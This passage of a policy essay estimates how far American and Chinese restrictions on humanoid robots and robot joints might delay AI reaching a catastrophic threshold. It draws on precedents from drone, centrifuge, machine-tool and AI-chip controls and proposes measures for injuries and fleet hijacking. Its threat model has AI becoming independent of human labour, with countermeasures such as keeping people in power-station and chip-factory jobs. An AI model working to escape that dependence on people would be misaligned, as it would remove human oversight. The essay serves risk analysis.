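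Developers may also find a substitute for data collected from real robots. Michael, who writes about AI and robotics, suggests that advanced general-purpose models might build much more realistic simulations or work out robot movements from existing video. Progress could then be sudden, and a restriction on robots would not prevent it. But AI coding agents have not dramatically sped up robotics yet, which Michael accepts as possible evidence that there is no substitute for real data.

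Robot hands could be a separate limit. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one of Unitree's robot hands has 94 sensors, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. The article argues that even very capable AI would need time to improve robot hands, because somebody has to make new materials and test whether they survive a month of heavy use. Binder disagrees that hardware is the bottleneck, pointing out that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s and that amputees farm and weld with simple hooks. His examples are convincing for much of heavy industry, but less so for repairs inside cramped equipment. No robot in Rivière and Denain's review had attempted to connect all the cables inside a computer case.

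Factories also need robots that rarely stop. At 99% reliability, a factory loses about five hours a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, and many industrial customers want 99.99%, which would cut the loss to about three minutes. Rintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, predicted that by the end of 2026 robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% general-purpose reliability, which would still mean failing one attempt in ten.

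Factory capacity would become the limit if control models suddenly improved, though it isn't yet. Denain and Rivière imagine demand jumping hugely at the end of 2027. A new robot factory takes at best six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American car plant could switch to making robots in six to ten months. They consider production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, and more than 15 million unlikely.

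If output reached 10 million a year and then doubled annually, there would be about 100 million humanoids by the end of 2033, the low end of Timothy B. Lee's range for widespread humanoids. Robot bodies would then be the last input to arrive, six years after the one before, and a lasting 50% cut in output would add a full year of delay if no other route opened first. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion and leave out robots that build robots, so the six-year gap could be much shorter.

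Restricting robot bodies is therefore likely to buy little delay now, except by reducing the data available to train control models. It could buy much more once those models are good, if the restriction is still in force and still hard to evade.

### An import bar

An import ban mainly changes where robots go. Suppose Americans would have bought 10% of the world's supply, and foreign buyers and American factories make up for 80% of the lost sales. The world then has 2% fewer robots, which is a delay of 11 days if the number of robots doubles every year. Even with no replacement, the delay would be eight weeks.

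Chinese manufacturers can still sell to a large home market. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* reports that Agibot took in almost 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025. Unitree's revenue in the third quarter, the first under the American bar, was about 70% higher than a year earlier. The Unitree figure is weak evidence, because the company's existing models are still on sale in the United States.

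The restriction would reduce the number of robots in America by more than it reduced the world total. If it cut the American number by 40%, after counting replacements, America would reach any given number of robots about nine months late. This delays the threshold only if the first dangerous AI has to use robots in America. If an AI could use robots in any country, the date would depend on the country with the most robots, which is likely to be China, where most humanoids stay.

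The effect on research might be larger. Ma (2026), in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, quotes Chinese analysts who expect the bar to slow American robotics research. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* also describes American start-ups that cannot find motors and sensors at home, and whose employees reportedly bring parts from China in their luggage to keep prototypes working. If American laboratories would have produced the first good control models, slowing their research could delay the last input. The allowance of 4,000 research imports per model makes such a delay unlikely for now.

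### A parts embargo

The part most likely to run short is the reducer, the gearing that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every suitable one went into them. Suppose an embargo removed half of that output. The remaining reducers would still be enough for 250,000 humanoids, more than five times the production rate in 2026, so the embargo would cause no delay at first. (In practice other machines need reducers too, so the shortage would come sooner.)

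If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach 250,000 in about 15 months, giving other suppliers that long to expand. Reducers require micrometre precision, but factories can make them without the clean rooms that chips need. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. An embargo would therefore cause a longer delay if it surprised manufacturers who were already short of reducers, and its effect would fade as new suppliers started production.

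If China embargoed actuators, an American humanoid maker's hardware costs could nearly double, and at Todd's learning rate the company would need about three doublings of production to bring them back down. It might fall three years behind, but Chinese companies would continue as before, so the embargo would cause little or no delay worldwide.

Higher prices may also cause less delay once the economy is fully automated. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly slow such an economy, because robots and chips make up a small share of its output. Machine tools and power stations make up a much larger share, and an embargo on robot joints does not cover them.

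### Deployment rules that reduce training data

A deployment rule delays the control models if it keeps robots out of places where they would have collected useful data. Suppose the amount of useful training data doubles every year, robots at work supply 40% of it, and a rule halves their share. Total data falls by 20%, and the delay is about four months. If developers replace three quarters of the missing data from other sources, the delay falls to about four weeks. Rintamaki lists many such sources, including simulation, internet videos, recordings from wearable cameras, and teleoperation.

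The delay depends heavily on the type of rule. A speed limit only slightly reduces the data a developer can collect, but a rule that keeps robots out of shops and homes removes data from varied surroundings, which is probably what developers need most to improve transfer. Such a rule could slow the development of control models more than an import ban that affects the same number of robots. It would have much less effect if it exempted research, or if developers collected their data in another country.

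### What shortens the delay

The American government wants more robots made in America, and a small increase in the growth rate can outweigh a large cut in supply. If subsidies shortened the doubling time by 5%, from 1 year to 0.95, the threshold would come eight months earlier after 13.3 doublings, while the import bar delays it by eight weeks at best. The subsidies would have to keep working for more than a decade to have that effect, but the bar already encourages investment. Digital Trends reports that the American companies Agility Robotics and Nori Robotics welcomed it as protection from cheaper Chinese competitors.

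A restriction may also push money and engineers from robots into other parts of AI. If they go into automated AI research, another route could open earlier, and the delay would be negative even if the robots arrived late.

Rivalry between countries can have the same effect. Binder argues that regulation will slow deployment but is very unlikely to stop it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and the country that allowed it would become much richer. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. The leading country might therefore speed up to secure its lead, and the one behind might drop its restrictions.

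Rivals do not always have to race, however. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, uses simple games to show this. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1 point, and a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other. Each player does better by building whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything, which costs each player 10 points. The average results for the first player are:

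| | Other player builds | Other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each government now does best by doing what the other does, so both can hold back if they trust each other to, but will race if they expect a race. Grace points out that countries have also held back from valuable technologies, such as the genetic modification of humans, without a formal agreement.

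The games concern powerful AI, and robots are a harder case because most of them are useful and harmless. A government is unlikely to think a warehouse humanoid carries a 50% chance of disaster. The American and Chinese rules also give neither country reason to think the other is holding back. Each country restricts the other's access while encouraging its own industry, so rivalry is more likely to shorten the delay than extend it.

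The delay may also shrink after a rule ends, because production may then grow faster than it would have without the rule. While the rule is in force, AI developers keep improving their models, customers postpone purchases, and investors know that demand is waiting. Suppose a 90% cut ends and production then doubles every six months instead of every year. It regains one lost doubling a year and catches up after 3.3 years. If, without the rule, the threshold would have come two years after the date the rule ended, the delay is eight months instead of 3.3 years.

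Such a recovery is plausible. Denain and Rivière found that American production of synthetic rubber, which had been flat, grew 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War, although the industry still took four years to build. Fast catch-up could itself be dangerous, because many robots would arrive at once, with better control models than they would have had earlier, and regulators would have less time to learn from small fleets.

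### Using the time

Even a short delay is worth measuring. A policy's effect is the difference between the dates with and without it, and much of the uncertainty about when AI will match human workers affects both dates equally. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error beside the uncertainty over whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, which is fair if the aim is to predict a date. Grace complains that people too often treat a temporary delay as worthless.

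A later catastrophe is better than an earlier one, since people live longer. But the delay makes a catastrophe less likely only if someone uses the time well. A rough estimate is:

reduction in risk = months of safety work × reduction per month × chance that developers adopt the results

Suppose researchers have 60 months before the threshold, each month of their work could lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and there is a 50% chance that developers everywhere adopt the results. The expected reduction is 3 points. A restriction that adds six months raises it to 3.3. But if the restriction also damages relations between countries and so lowers the chance of adoption to 40%, the expected reduction is 2.64 points, which is less than with no restriction.

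The timing of the extra months also matters. Grace mentions the argument that safety researchers work best just before dangerous AI arrives, when they can study systems much like it. If so, six more months with nearly dangerous AI are more useful than six more months with today's robots, and a restriction that slows only the early stages adds the less useful months.

Some useful work during the delay is specific to robots. Engineers could develop a way to stop a humanoid safely without relying on its main computer, and governments could divide control over military robots before armies have many of them. Governments could also decide which jobs in power stations and chip factories should stay with people, so that AI systems keep depending on human cooperation. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* asks whether regulation or supply problems could keep robots out of chip production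 for a meaningful time after they can do the work. A rule aimed at those few workplaces might delay self-sufficient AI more than a ban on foreign robot vacuums, though it would have to withstand strong commercial pressure. Neither the American bar nor the Chinese licensing rule assigns this work to anyone, so other institutions would have to fund it and start before the delay ends.

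## What earlier controls on equipment achieved

Any estimate of the delay a restriction causes depends on how much supply it removes and how much of that supply leaks back. Nobody has measured either for robots, but earlier controls on drones, uranium centrifuges, precision machine tools and AI chips give some idea of both. For each control, researchers or users later described how quickly the people it targeted found substitutes. It is much harder to find out how much of any delay the control itself caused.

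### Drones

The American ban on foreign drones is the closest precedent, because the robot ban follows the same pattern. On 22 December 2025 the FCC (2025) added foreign-made drones and their critical components to the Covered List. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* notes that drones are the only recent category that explicitly includes components, such as flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors. According to the FCC (2026), a component counts only if its maker designed it mainly for drones, so a general-purpose camera is still allowed. The exemptions cover drones on a Pentagon-approved list, drones that pass the 65% origin test, and simple toys under 150 grams.

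The ban removed very little supply at first because models that the FCC had already authorised stayed on sale. This helped buyers, who had few alternatives. Digital Camera World's *The US has now banned all new foreign-made drones* reported that hardly any American company made consumer drones. Skydio, the best-known American maker, had left that market in 2023, and the cheapest drone from Freefly, another American maker, cost $22,995.

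Ten months later, an estimated 80 to 90% of the roughly 6,000 American police agencies with drones still used ones from DJI, a Chinese company, according to NPR's *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are hurting cash-strapped police departments* (2026). The estimate comes from a police drone association whose sponsors include DJI and some of its American competitors. It counts agencies rather than drones, so it would include a department with one DJI drone and nine American ones. The government has since put tariffs of 15 to 100% on some foreign drones, so if DJI's share falls, the bar will be only one possible cause.

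State bans had a faster effect because some stopped agencies from flying drones they already owned. At least half a dozen states have restricted Chinese drones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police concerned about the ban on Chinese-made drones* (2025), and Florida set aside $25 million in 2023 to help replace them. DroneXL (2025), a trade site that opposes the Florida ban, reports that a county fire department paid $10,000 to $15,000 for each replacement, compared with about $2,500 for a similar DJI model. Florida's fund would buy about 1,670 drones at $15,000 each, or 10,000 at $2,500.

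The price gap probably varies a lot between models. DroneXL also reports that a sheriff's office asked for $150,000 to replace 38 drones, or less than $4,000 each.

Florida police also complained about the quality of the approved drones. An Orlando sergeant told legislators that drones from approved makers had failed five times in eighteen months, while DJI's had not failed, according to the Miami Herald. Local 10 (2023) reports testimony that a battery from an approved drone caught fire in an officer's car, and that lawmakers were soon trying to let agencies fly Chinese drones again. Nobody gave the number of flights, so the failure rate is unknown. The witnesses also wanted their old drones back. But a sergeant from another county said the American drones could not fly at night, which is a serious loss whatever the failure rate.

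A drone ban can also return dangerous work to people. In Ocean County, New Jersey, a man wanted for murder fired on police from inside a house. An officer flew a small DJI drone through a broken window and found that the man had killed himself. Without the drone, officers might have entered the house without knowing whether he was still alive.

American producers may still catch up. The head of Hylio, a Texas company that makes crop-spraying drones, told The Independent in *FCC bans new Chinese-made drones, citing security risks* that new investment was helping him expand and would bring prices down. He has an interest in saying so, and ten months is too short to judge. Of the four cases, though, drones offer the best chance to measure a ban's effect properly. Researchers could compare agencies in Florida with similar ones in states that had no ban, before and after 2023, to separate the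 effect of the ban from changes in the wider drone market.

China has restricted drone parts as well as finished drones. Since September 2023 it has required export licences for certain engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio. As a result, Skydio lost its main supply of batteries and rationed its customers to one battery per drone. It did not expect new suppliers until the following spring, about six months later, even though many companies around the world make batteries.

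Licences have done less to limit wartime supply. Both sides in Ukraine have continued to build large numbers of drones with Chinese parts. *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards* (Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) examines how buyers secretly obtained military and dual-use items for drones used against Ukraine. Small motors and cameras have so many civilian uses that an exporter may not know who the final customer is.

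### Uranium centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form at very high speed to separate the type needed for a bomb. Supplier countries have long refused to sell centrifuge parts and special materials to states they distrust. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that refusing to sell them no longer keeps states from building the basic 1960s design, because nearly any state can build it without foreign help or controlled materials.

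Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that the technical barrier to building centrifuges slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Tools that had been state of the art in the 1950s became ordinary, and more than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently.

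In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery reports Kemp's estimates that countries designing a simple centrifuge themselves needed about two years on average, while Pakistan needed six for a more advanced one based on stolen European plans. The plans were incomplete and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own in favour of the stolen one, and then had to buy foreign parts that it could not make itself.

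Buying abroad also exposed the programme and its customers. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold the same technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and American and British intelligence had infiltrated his network by 2000. In 2003 they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory and had the ship carrying it to Libya intercepted. Montgomery considers the spread of this technology a net success for nonproliferation because it drew countries into a slow and visible route.

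Export controls can slow a country that depends on imports, but they do little against one that settles for a simple design and builds it at home. Lisa Langdon Koch, a political scientist, argued in 2019 that supply controls frustrate and slow weapons programmes, a weaker claim than saying they stop them. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig found statistically that states with sensitive foreign assistance or strong domestic capacity are more likely to produce nuclear weapons. This might be partly because the states that try hardest to get help are also the most determined to build a bomb.

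Whole bomb projects seem to show a much longer delay. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 serious projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about 17 years.

Hymans attributes those ten extra years to bad management in states whose leaders interfered with their scientists. Iraq, for example, spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. He doesn't credit controls, because inspections and export bans were feeble until the early 1990s and the slowdown was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s. Lack of money doesn't generally explain the failures either, since the countries that failed had been richer on average than those that succeeded.

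Still, Kemp accepts that technical barriers can make a badly run programme worse, so the ten years cannot be neatly divided between management and controls. The data are also biased in the other direction, because they omit projects that never started. Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to halt existing weapons programmes but have deterred states from starting new ones. He studied sanctions, not equipment controls, but the same problem would arise with robots, because a start-up that gives up when it cannot buy joints leaves no late product to measure.

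### Precision machine tools

Machine tools cut metal parts to shape, and the best can make parts that ordinary workshops can't. During the Cold War, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan tried to keep the most advanced machine tools from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which operated from 1949 to 1994. CoCom also controlled exports of computers, telecommunications and power equipment. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) uses CoCom's record to assess today's controls on China.

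The most famous failure of export controls came to light in 1987, when American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually advanced, quiet propellers. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken the rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery.

The case shows a weakness in judging a control by the share of equipment that leaks. A navy needs few propellers, so a handful of machines can supply it for years. The leaked machines were a tiny share of all the machine tools that Western companies sold, but they defeated the purpose of the control. The same problem arises with robots used for research. If a hundred smuggled humanoids are enough to train a good control model, stopping 99% of shipments may not slow its development at all. A 99% cut would matter a great deal to an AI that needed robots to run power stations, because it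 would need vastly more of them.

Leakage also depends on which countries stay outside the agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments banned most sales of machine tools to Russia. Chinese manufacturers replaced many of the lost imports, and dealers in third countries continued to supply some Western machines. CoCom members had faced less competition because they made most of the best equipment.

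The best-known estimate of delay also concerns CoCom's controls. Lind and Mastanduno report that in 1978 Maurice Mountain, the head of export controls at the US Defense Department, said the restrictions on electronics had helped give the United States a lead of about two to five years, though he was judging his own department's work. A few years later, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

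Even if Mountain was right about the lead, the controls caused only part of it. If they caused half, they accounted for a delay of one to two and a half years. Lind and Mastanduno think that controls probably mattered but that Soviet inefficiency may have mattered most, since Soviet industry often failed to use the foreign technology it did obtain. They quote Philip Hanson, another historian of the embargo, who also said only that it was "probably" an important constraint.

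These doubts apply more strongly to controls on China, whose companies are good at absorbing and improving foreign technology. Lind and Mastanduno also expect controls to expand over time, which makes them harder to enforce and gives allies more reasons to defect. China's licensing office could face the same difficulty if it extended its robot rules from a few powerful joints to ordinary ones, because far more suppliers would want to get around them.

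### AI chips

Advanced AI chips ought to be the easiest of these items to control, because so few companies can make them, but the United States has repeatedly changed its restrictions on selling them to China. The restrictions began in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip modified to stay within the first limits, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the government tightened the rules a year later. In 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, another chip with reduced capabilities, and then allowed them again within months.

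The controls have had real effects. Lind and Mastanduno cite reports that equipment shortages at Chinese chipmakers led to severe bottlenecks and few usable chips. But they describe how Huawei recovered with its own technology and new products after newspapers had called it crippled. They quote the historian Chris Miller, who says that even the most effective controls can only "throw sand in the gears".

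Smuggling is hard to measure because smugglers conceal their sales. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. Leading companies use 100,000 or more to train a model, so this is a small share, but it covers only one network and is therefore a minimum. Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them by renting computers abroad, which is why the United States restricted remote access in November 2026.

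The gap between Chinese and American AI models does not by itself show how long the controls delayed Chinese models, though some people judge the controls by it. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at about seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The measured gap of seven months isn't enough to determine the controls' effect, because that depends on how far Chinese models would have trailed without them. If they would have trailed by four months, the controls added three. If they would have trailed by nine, because developers with plenty of chips would have had less reason to make their software efficient, the controls shortened the gap by two.

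Other factors affect the gap. American companies have had more money to spend on computing, which would leave Chinese developers behind even without export controls. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the answers American models give, which helps them catch up without more chips. Early on, they could also use chips bought before the rules took effect.

If chip restrictions mainly limit quantity, a country's best model is a poor measure of their effect. A company with few chips might train one excellent model but be unable to run it for many customers. The restriction would barely affect test scores, but it would greatly reduce how much AI the country could use. Similarly, a rule on robots might leave the best laboratory demonstration unaffected while keeping thousands of machines out of warehouses.

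### How robots compare

The precedents differ from robots, and from each other, in ways that affect how quickly a control fails.

| Item | Suppliers | Ease of copying | Size | Need for parts and support | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Many, mostly Chinese | Easy to build, hard to match on price | Small | High, especially batteries | Clear: place of production |
| Basic centrifuges | Almost any determined state | Easy for a simple design | Plants are easy to hide | Low if made at home | Clear for listed parts, but simple designs avoid them |
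| Precision machine tools | Few in the Cold War, more now | Hard | Large | High | Measurable precision |
| AI chips | Very few | Very hard | Very small | Low | Clear, but makers design just below it |
| Legged robots | Many, mostly Chinese | Moderate | Large | High | Clear for weight, less so for speed set by software |
| Robot joints | Many for ordinary joints, fewer for precise ones | Moderate | Small | They are the spare parts | Clear for torque, unclear for intended use |
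| Control models | A growing number | Trivial once published | None | Need adapting to each robot | Unclear |

The American ban on finished robots most closely resembles the controls on drones. It clearly defines what it covers, but older models stay on sale, and the buyers it hurts soon ask for exemptions. Florida's police found sympathetic lawmakers within weeks, and Intel received a robot waiver within three months.

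Robot joints fall between centrifuges and machine tools, because a company that cannot buy the best gearing may manage with a simpler, heavier design. Kemp's comparison suggests that this could even be faster. An American company might do better to design a robot around parts it can already make than to spend years trying to reproduce a Chinese joint.

Centrifuge plans are a better guide to published control models than chips are, because people can copy both plans and models. But Pakistan's engineers had to guess at the missing parts of the plans, while a developer who downloads a complete control model can run it the same day, even if adapting it to a different robot takes longer.

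Spare parts may give governments more influence over robots than over chips. A chip can run for years without its maker's help, so a smuggled one is nearly as good as a legal one. A humanoid that wears out its motors every few weeks depends much more on its supplier. If the supplier cut off parts, robots already delivered could stop working. The battery shortage at Skydio was a small example, and a country with a large fleet of imported robots could face the same problem in many warehouses at once. Owners could prepare by stockpiling parts, as companies do with chips before new controls.

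Controls can also provide information even when they delay nothing. Intelligence services learned a lot from the parts that Khan's customers ordered. A licensing office could notice a buyer who suddenly wanted thousands of powerful robot joints. But centrifuge parts have few other uses, while ordinary factories buy robot joints all the time, so there would be many false alarms. Montgomery notes that even with centrifuges, a suspicious Iraqi order for aluminium tubes turned out to be for rocket motors.

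### Leakage and delay for robots

None of the four cases provides a reliable leakage rate, so any figure for robots is a judgement. For ordinary robots and joints, an estimate of 50 to 95% leakage within about three years seems reasonable. The lower end allows for the high prices and limited capacity of suppliers outside China. The upper end reflects how many companies could enter the market, and how Russia found other machine tools when Western ones became scarce. Leakage might stay below 50% for a few years if a control covered only the most precise parts and all the main suppliers joined it.

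If production doubles every year, a 90% cut in supply causes a delay of about ten months when leakage is 50%, but only just over three weeks when leakage is 95%. At the recent rate of growth in humanoid production, both delays would be half as long.

For a single country that loses access, the precedents support an estimated delay of zero to about two years. Skydio expected to wait about six months for batteries, and a simple home-grown centrifuge took about two years. Mountain's five-year figure is best treated as an outer limit, because it describes the whole American lead over an economy that was bad at using new technology. The 17-year figure for later bomb projects is not a usable precedent, because mismanagement explains too much of that time.

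The comparison with catastrophic AI is weakest here, because these are delays only for the country that the control targets. CoCom tried to keep the Soviet Union behind the West. If it made Soviet engineers wait three years for a certain kind of chip, it did not delay the chip's first appearance, because Western companies had already built it. The date when AI reaches a catastrophic threshold depends on whoever gets there first, so slowing a country in second place does not change it.

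Slowing the leading country helps only until another overtakes it. If the United States would have crossed the threshold in 2036 and China in 2037, a restriction that delays the United States by two years delays the first crossing by only one. China's control over joints could cause this kind of delay if American developers were ahead and depended on Chinese robots. The American restriction cannot slow China much, since most Chinese humanoids already stay in China. Based on these cases, either country's rule alone would probably delay the worldwide date by between nothing and a few months.

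A joint restriction by both countries could do more, but none of the four precedents is a good model for it. CoCom's members agreed because they shared an enemy and wanted to keep the technology for themselves. To delay a catastrophe, the leading countries would have to deny equipment to their own companies, and many more people want robots than ever wanted centrifuges. The technical barrier to centrifuges took about two decades to disappear with only human engineers working on it, but capable AI could help designers find a substitute for a scarce robot joint in far less time.

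## What must be measured before a restriction is credited with safety

Nobody can now set up the comparison that would show how much CoCom's controls slowed Soviet industry. Robot restrictions are new enough that governments could still collect the right data, which differ for each of the three outcomes.

| | Injuries | Mass hijacking | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The rule reduces injuries for the same amount of work | The rule reduces how many robots one attack can reach, or how long they stay under hostile control | The rule postpones the date when AI reaches a catastrophic threshold |
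| Comparison | Similar workplaces without the rule, including those where people do the work | The robots that buyers would otherwise have bought | The worldwide date without the rule |
| Main data | Injuries, robot-hours and work done | Robots per update channel, security tests, time to disable a fleet | Worldwide production, licence refusals, substitutes, human labour still needed |
| Result that would refute it | Injuries per unit of work fall no faster under the rule than elsewhere | Replacement robots fail the same tests as often and depend on servers at least as large | Worldwide production soon returns to its expected path, or another route to catastrophe opens first |

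### How many safe hours are enough

Claims about injuries often start from the fact that none have been reported. In mid-2026 the Arabic-language site Al Wakeel News reported that there had been no serious accidents or deaths involving humanoid robots. How much this proves depends on how many hours the robots ran, which the article does not give.

If robots injure people at an average rate of r per hour, and the injuries are independent of one another, the chance of no injuries in n hours is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. That chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. At any higher rate, there would have been at least one injury more than 95% of the time. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore:

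highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ hours without an injury

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 patients. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures fewer than 1 person per 100,000 hours, a manufacturer needs 300,000 hours without an injury, or 150 robots working full time for a year. If one injury occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours.

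The operating hours also have to come from conditions similar to the use in question. 300,000 hours of dancing behind a rope are little evidence that a robot is safe in a warehouse. Hours logged before a major software update are weaker evidence too.

Some robots are only partly autonomous. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* reports that NEO, a household humanoid from the company 1X, is about 60 to 70% autonomous, and that a person wearing a headset handles the rest. If those shares apply to its hours, 300,000 hours without an injury would include only 180,000 to 210,000 autonomous hours. The upper limit on the injury rate for the robot acting alone would then be about 1.4 to 1.7 per 100,000 hours, rather than 1. Companies should log autonomous and human-operated hours separately.

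Showing that a rule works takes far more hours of robot operation than showing that a robot is fairly safe. Suppose a rule halves the injury rate from 2 to 1 per 100,000 hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 2.4 million robot-hours with the rule and as many without it. Each group would need 1,200 robots working full time for a year, and there would be about 24 injuries with the rule and 47 without it. Until humanoids do that much ordinary work, evaluators will have to rely on measurements such as stopping distance.

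### What existing injury reports leave out

American injury records have had no standard code for robots. This makes it hard to tell how often robot-related injuries happen, according to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency quoted in Claims Journal (2019). Investigators in Washington state therefore search injury records for keywords, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*.

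*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on a much larger scale. Keywords picked out 2,399 claims, and three reviewers read each one and confirmed that 1,076 involved robots. Each claim described the injury in only one to three sentences, so in 55% of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third they could not tell whether it had power. The researchers could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every employer, and the claims did not record robot-hours.

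Only 64 of the Ohio claims, or 5.9%, involved mobile robots. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 from injury reports that employers send to the federal safety agency OSHA. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, or 30%. The OSHA reports are more recent than the Ohio claims and cover only severe injuries. The Ohio data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and probably include some of the biggest users of warehouse robots. An official could make mobile robots look like a minor or a major hazard by choosing one database over the other.

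Both databases cover workers, not customers or passers-by. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes a humanoid that kicked a child during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang. The child was not seriously hurt. The site also describes a service robot that hit a table and sent dishes flying in a California restaurant. Since many humanoids are used in shows and shops, a reporting system limited to employees would not cover many of the people near them.

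The closest model for a better system is the crash reporting that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires for driverless cars. Companies must report serious crashes within five days, and the agency publishes the reports every month. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and that a company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them.

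The rules also changed in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, so a fall in reports after that date does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. Consumer Reports complains in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new rules do too little about companies that fail to report.

In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add fleet mileage or near misses to its crash reporting order. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the order is an early warning system, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison. This is a sensible way to find defects, but it does not produce the injury rates that an evaluation needs. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* reports that a planned rule may require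 fleet numbers and miles travelled.

The work involved is a weak objection to a similar system for robots. NHTSA expects about 110 companies to spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on its programme, or roughly 175 hours each. A networked robot could log its running time automatically. Each injury report would have to include the robot's model and software version, who or what was controlling it, the task, the severity of the injury, and whether the injured person was a worker or a member of the public. Manufacturers or large operators would report total hours every month, even when nobody had been hurt.

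### Comparing places that adopt a rule at different times

A before-and-after comparison attributes to a rule the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. A better design compares places that adopt the rule at different times. Suppose one region requires robots to keep a minimum distance from people in 2028, and its injury rate falls from 3.0 to 1.8 per 100,000 hours. In a similar region without the rule, the rate falls from 3.2 to 2.6. The first region's rate fell by 1.2 and the second's by 0.6, so the rule's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.6 injuries per 100,000 hours.

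If the second region adopts the rule in 2030 and then has a similar extra fall, coincidence is a less likely explanation. Researchers should check that the two regions followed similar trends before 2028. They should also count injuries to people who take over the robots' work, and measure injuries per box moved as well as per hour.

The EU's Machinery Regulation offers an early test. It takes effect in January 2027, and changes to the AI Act's timetable do not postpone it, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). It starts on the same day in all member states, so researchers would have to compare the EU with other countries, or machines sold just before that date with those sold just after. Manufacturers often sell one design everywhere, so the regulation could also make robots safer outside the EU, and comparing countries would then miss part of its effect. Someone would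 also need to record injuries and hours under the old rules, and by December 2026 only weeks remain to collect that data.

ISO 25785-1, the coming standard for legged robots, could allow a stronger test. Kikar HaShabbat reports that it should take effect only around 2028. Companies that adopt the standard early may already be more careful than the rest, which would make it look better than it is. A company with 40 warehouses could avoid this problem by choosing at random which sites adopt it first.

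The American ban on foreign robots will be harder to evaluate because it took effect nationwide on one day and left older models on sale. Researchers could compare companies that happened to replace their robots shortly before 28 July 2026 with similar companies that were due to replace theirs shortly after.

### Counting, testing and stopping fleets

A clean record is even weaker evidence about hijacking, because one attack can affect a whole fleet. Three years without a mass hijacking would only show, by the same rule of three, that such attacks probably happen less than once a year on average. Regulators therefore have to measure how exposed the robots are to attack.

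The first measurement needed is a count of robots by model, software version and update channel. Sales figures are not enough, because two brands may use the same cloud service and one brand may divide its robots among several. The most useful figure is the largest number of robots that an attacker could reach through one server or key. Identifying machines individually has a precedent, as Perlo and colleagues note that American drones must broadcast their identity and location. A robot register could instead use monthly totals from each manufacturer, which would also give attackers less to steal.

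Suppose the Chinese-made share of American robots falls from 80% to 30% after the import ban, while the largest number of robots connected to one server rises from 8,000 to 12,000. Officials could say that the country depends less on Chinese manufacturers, but not that a single attack would reach fewer robots.

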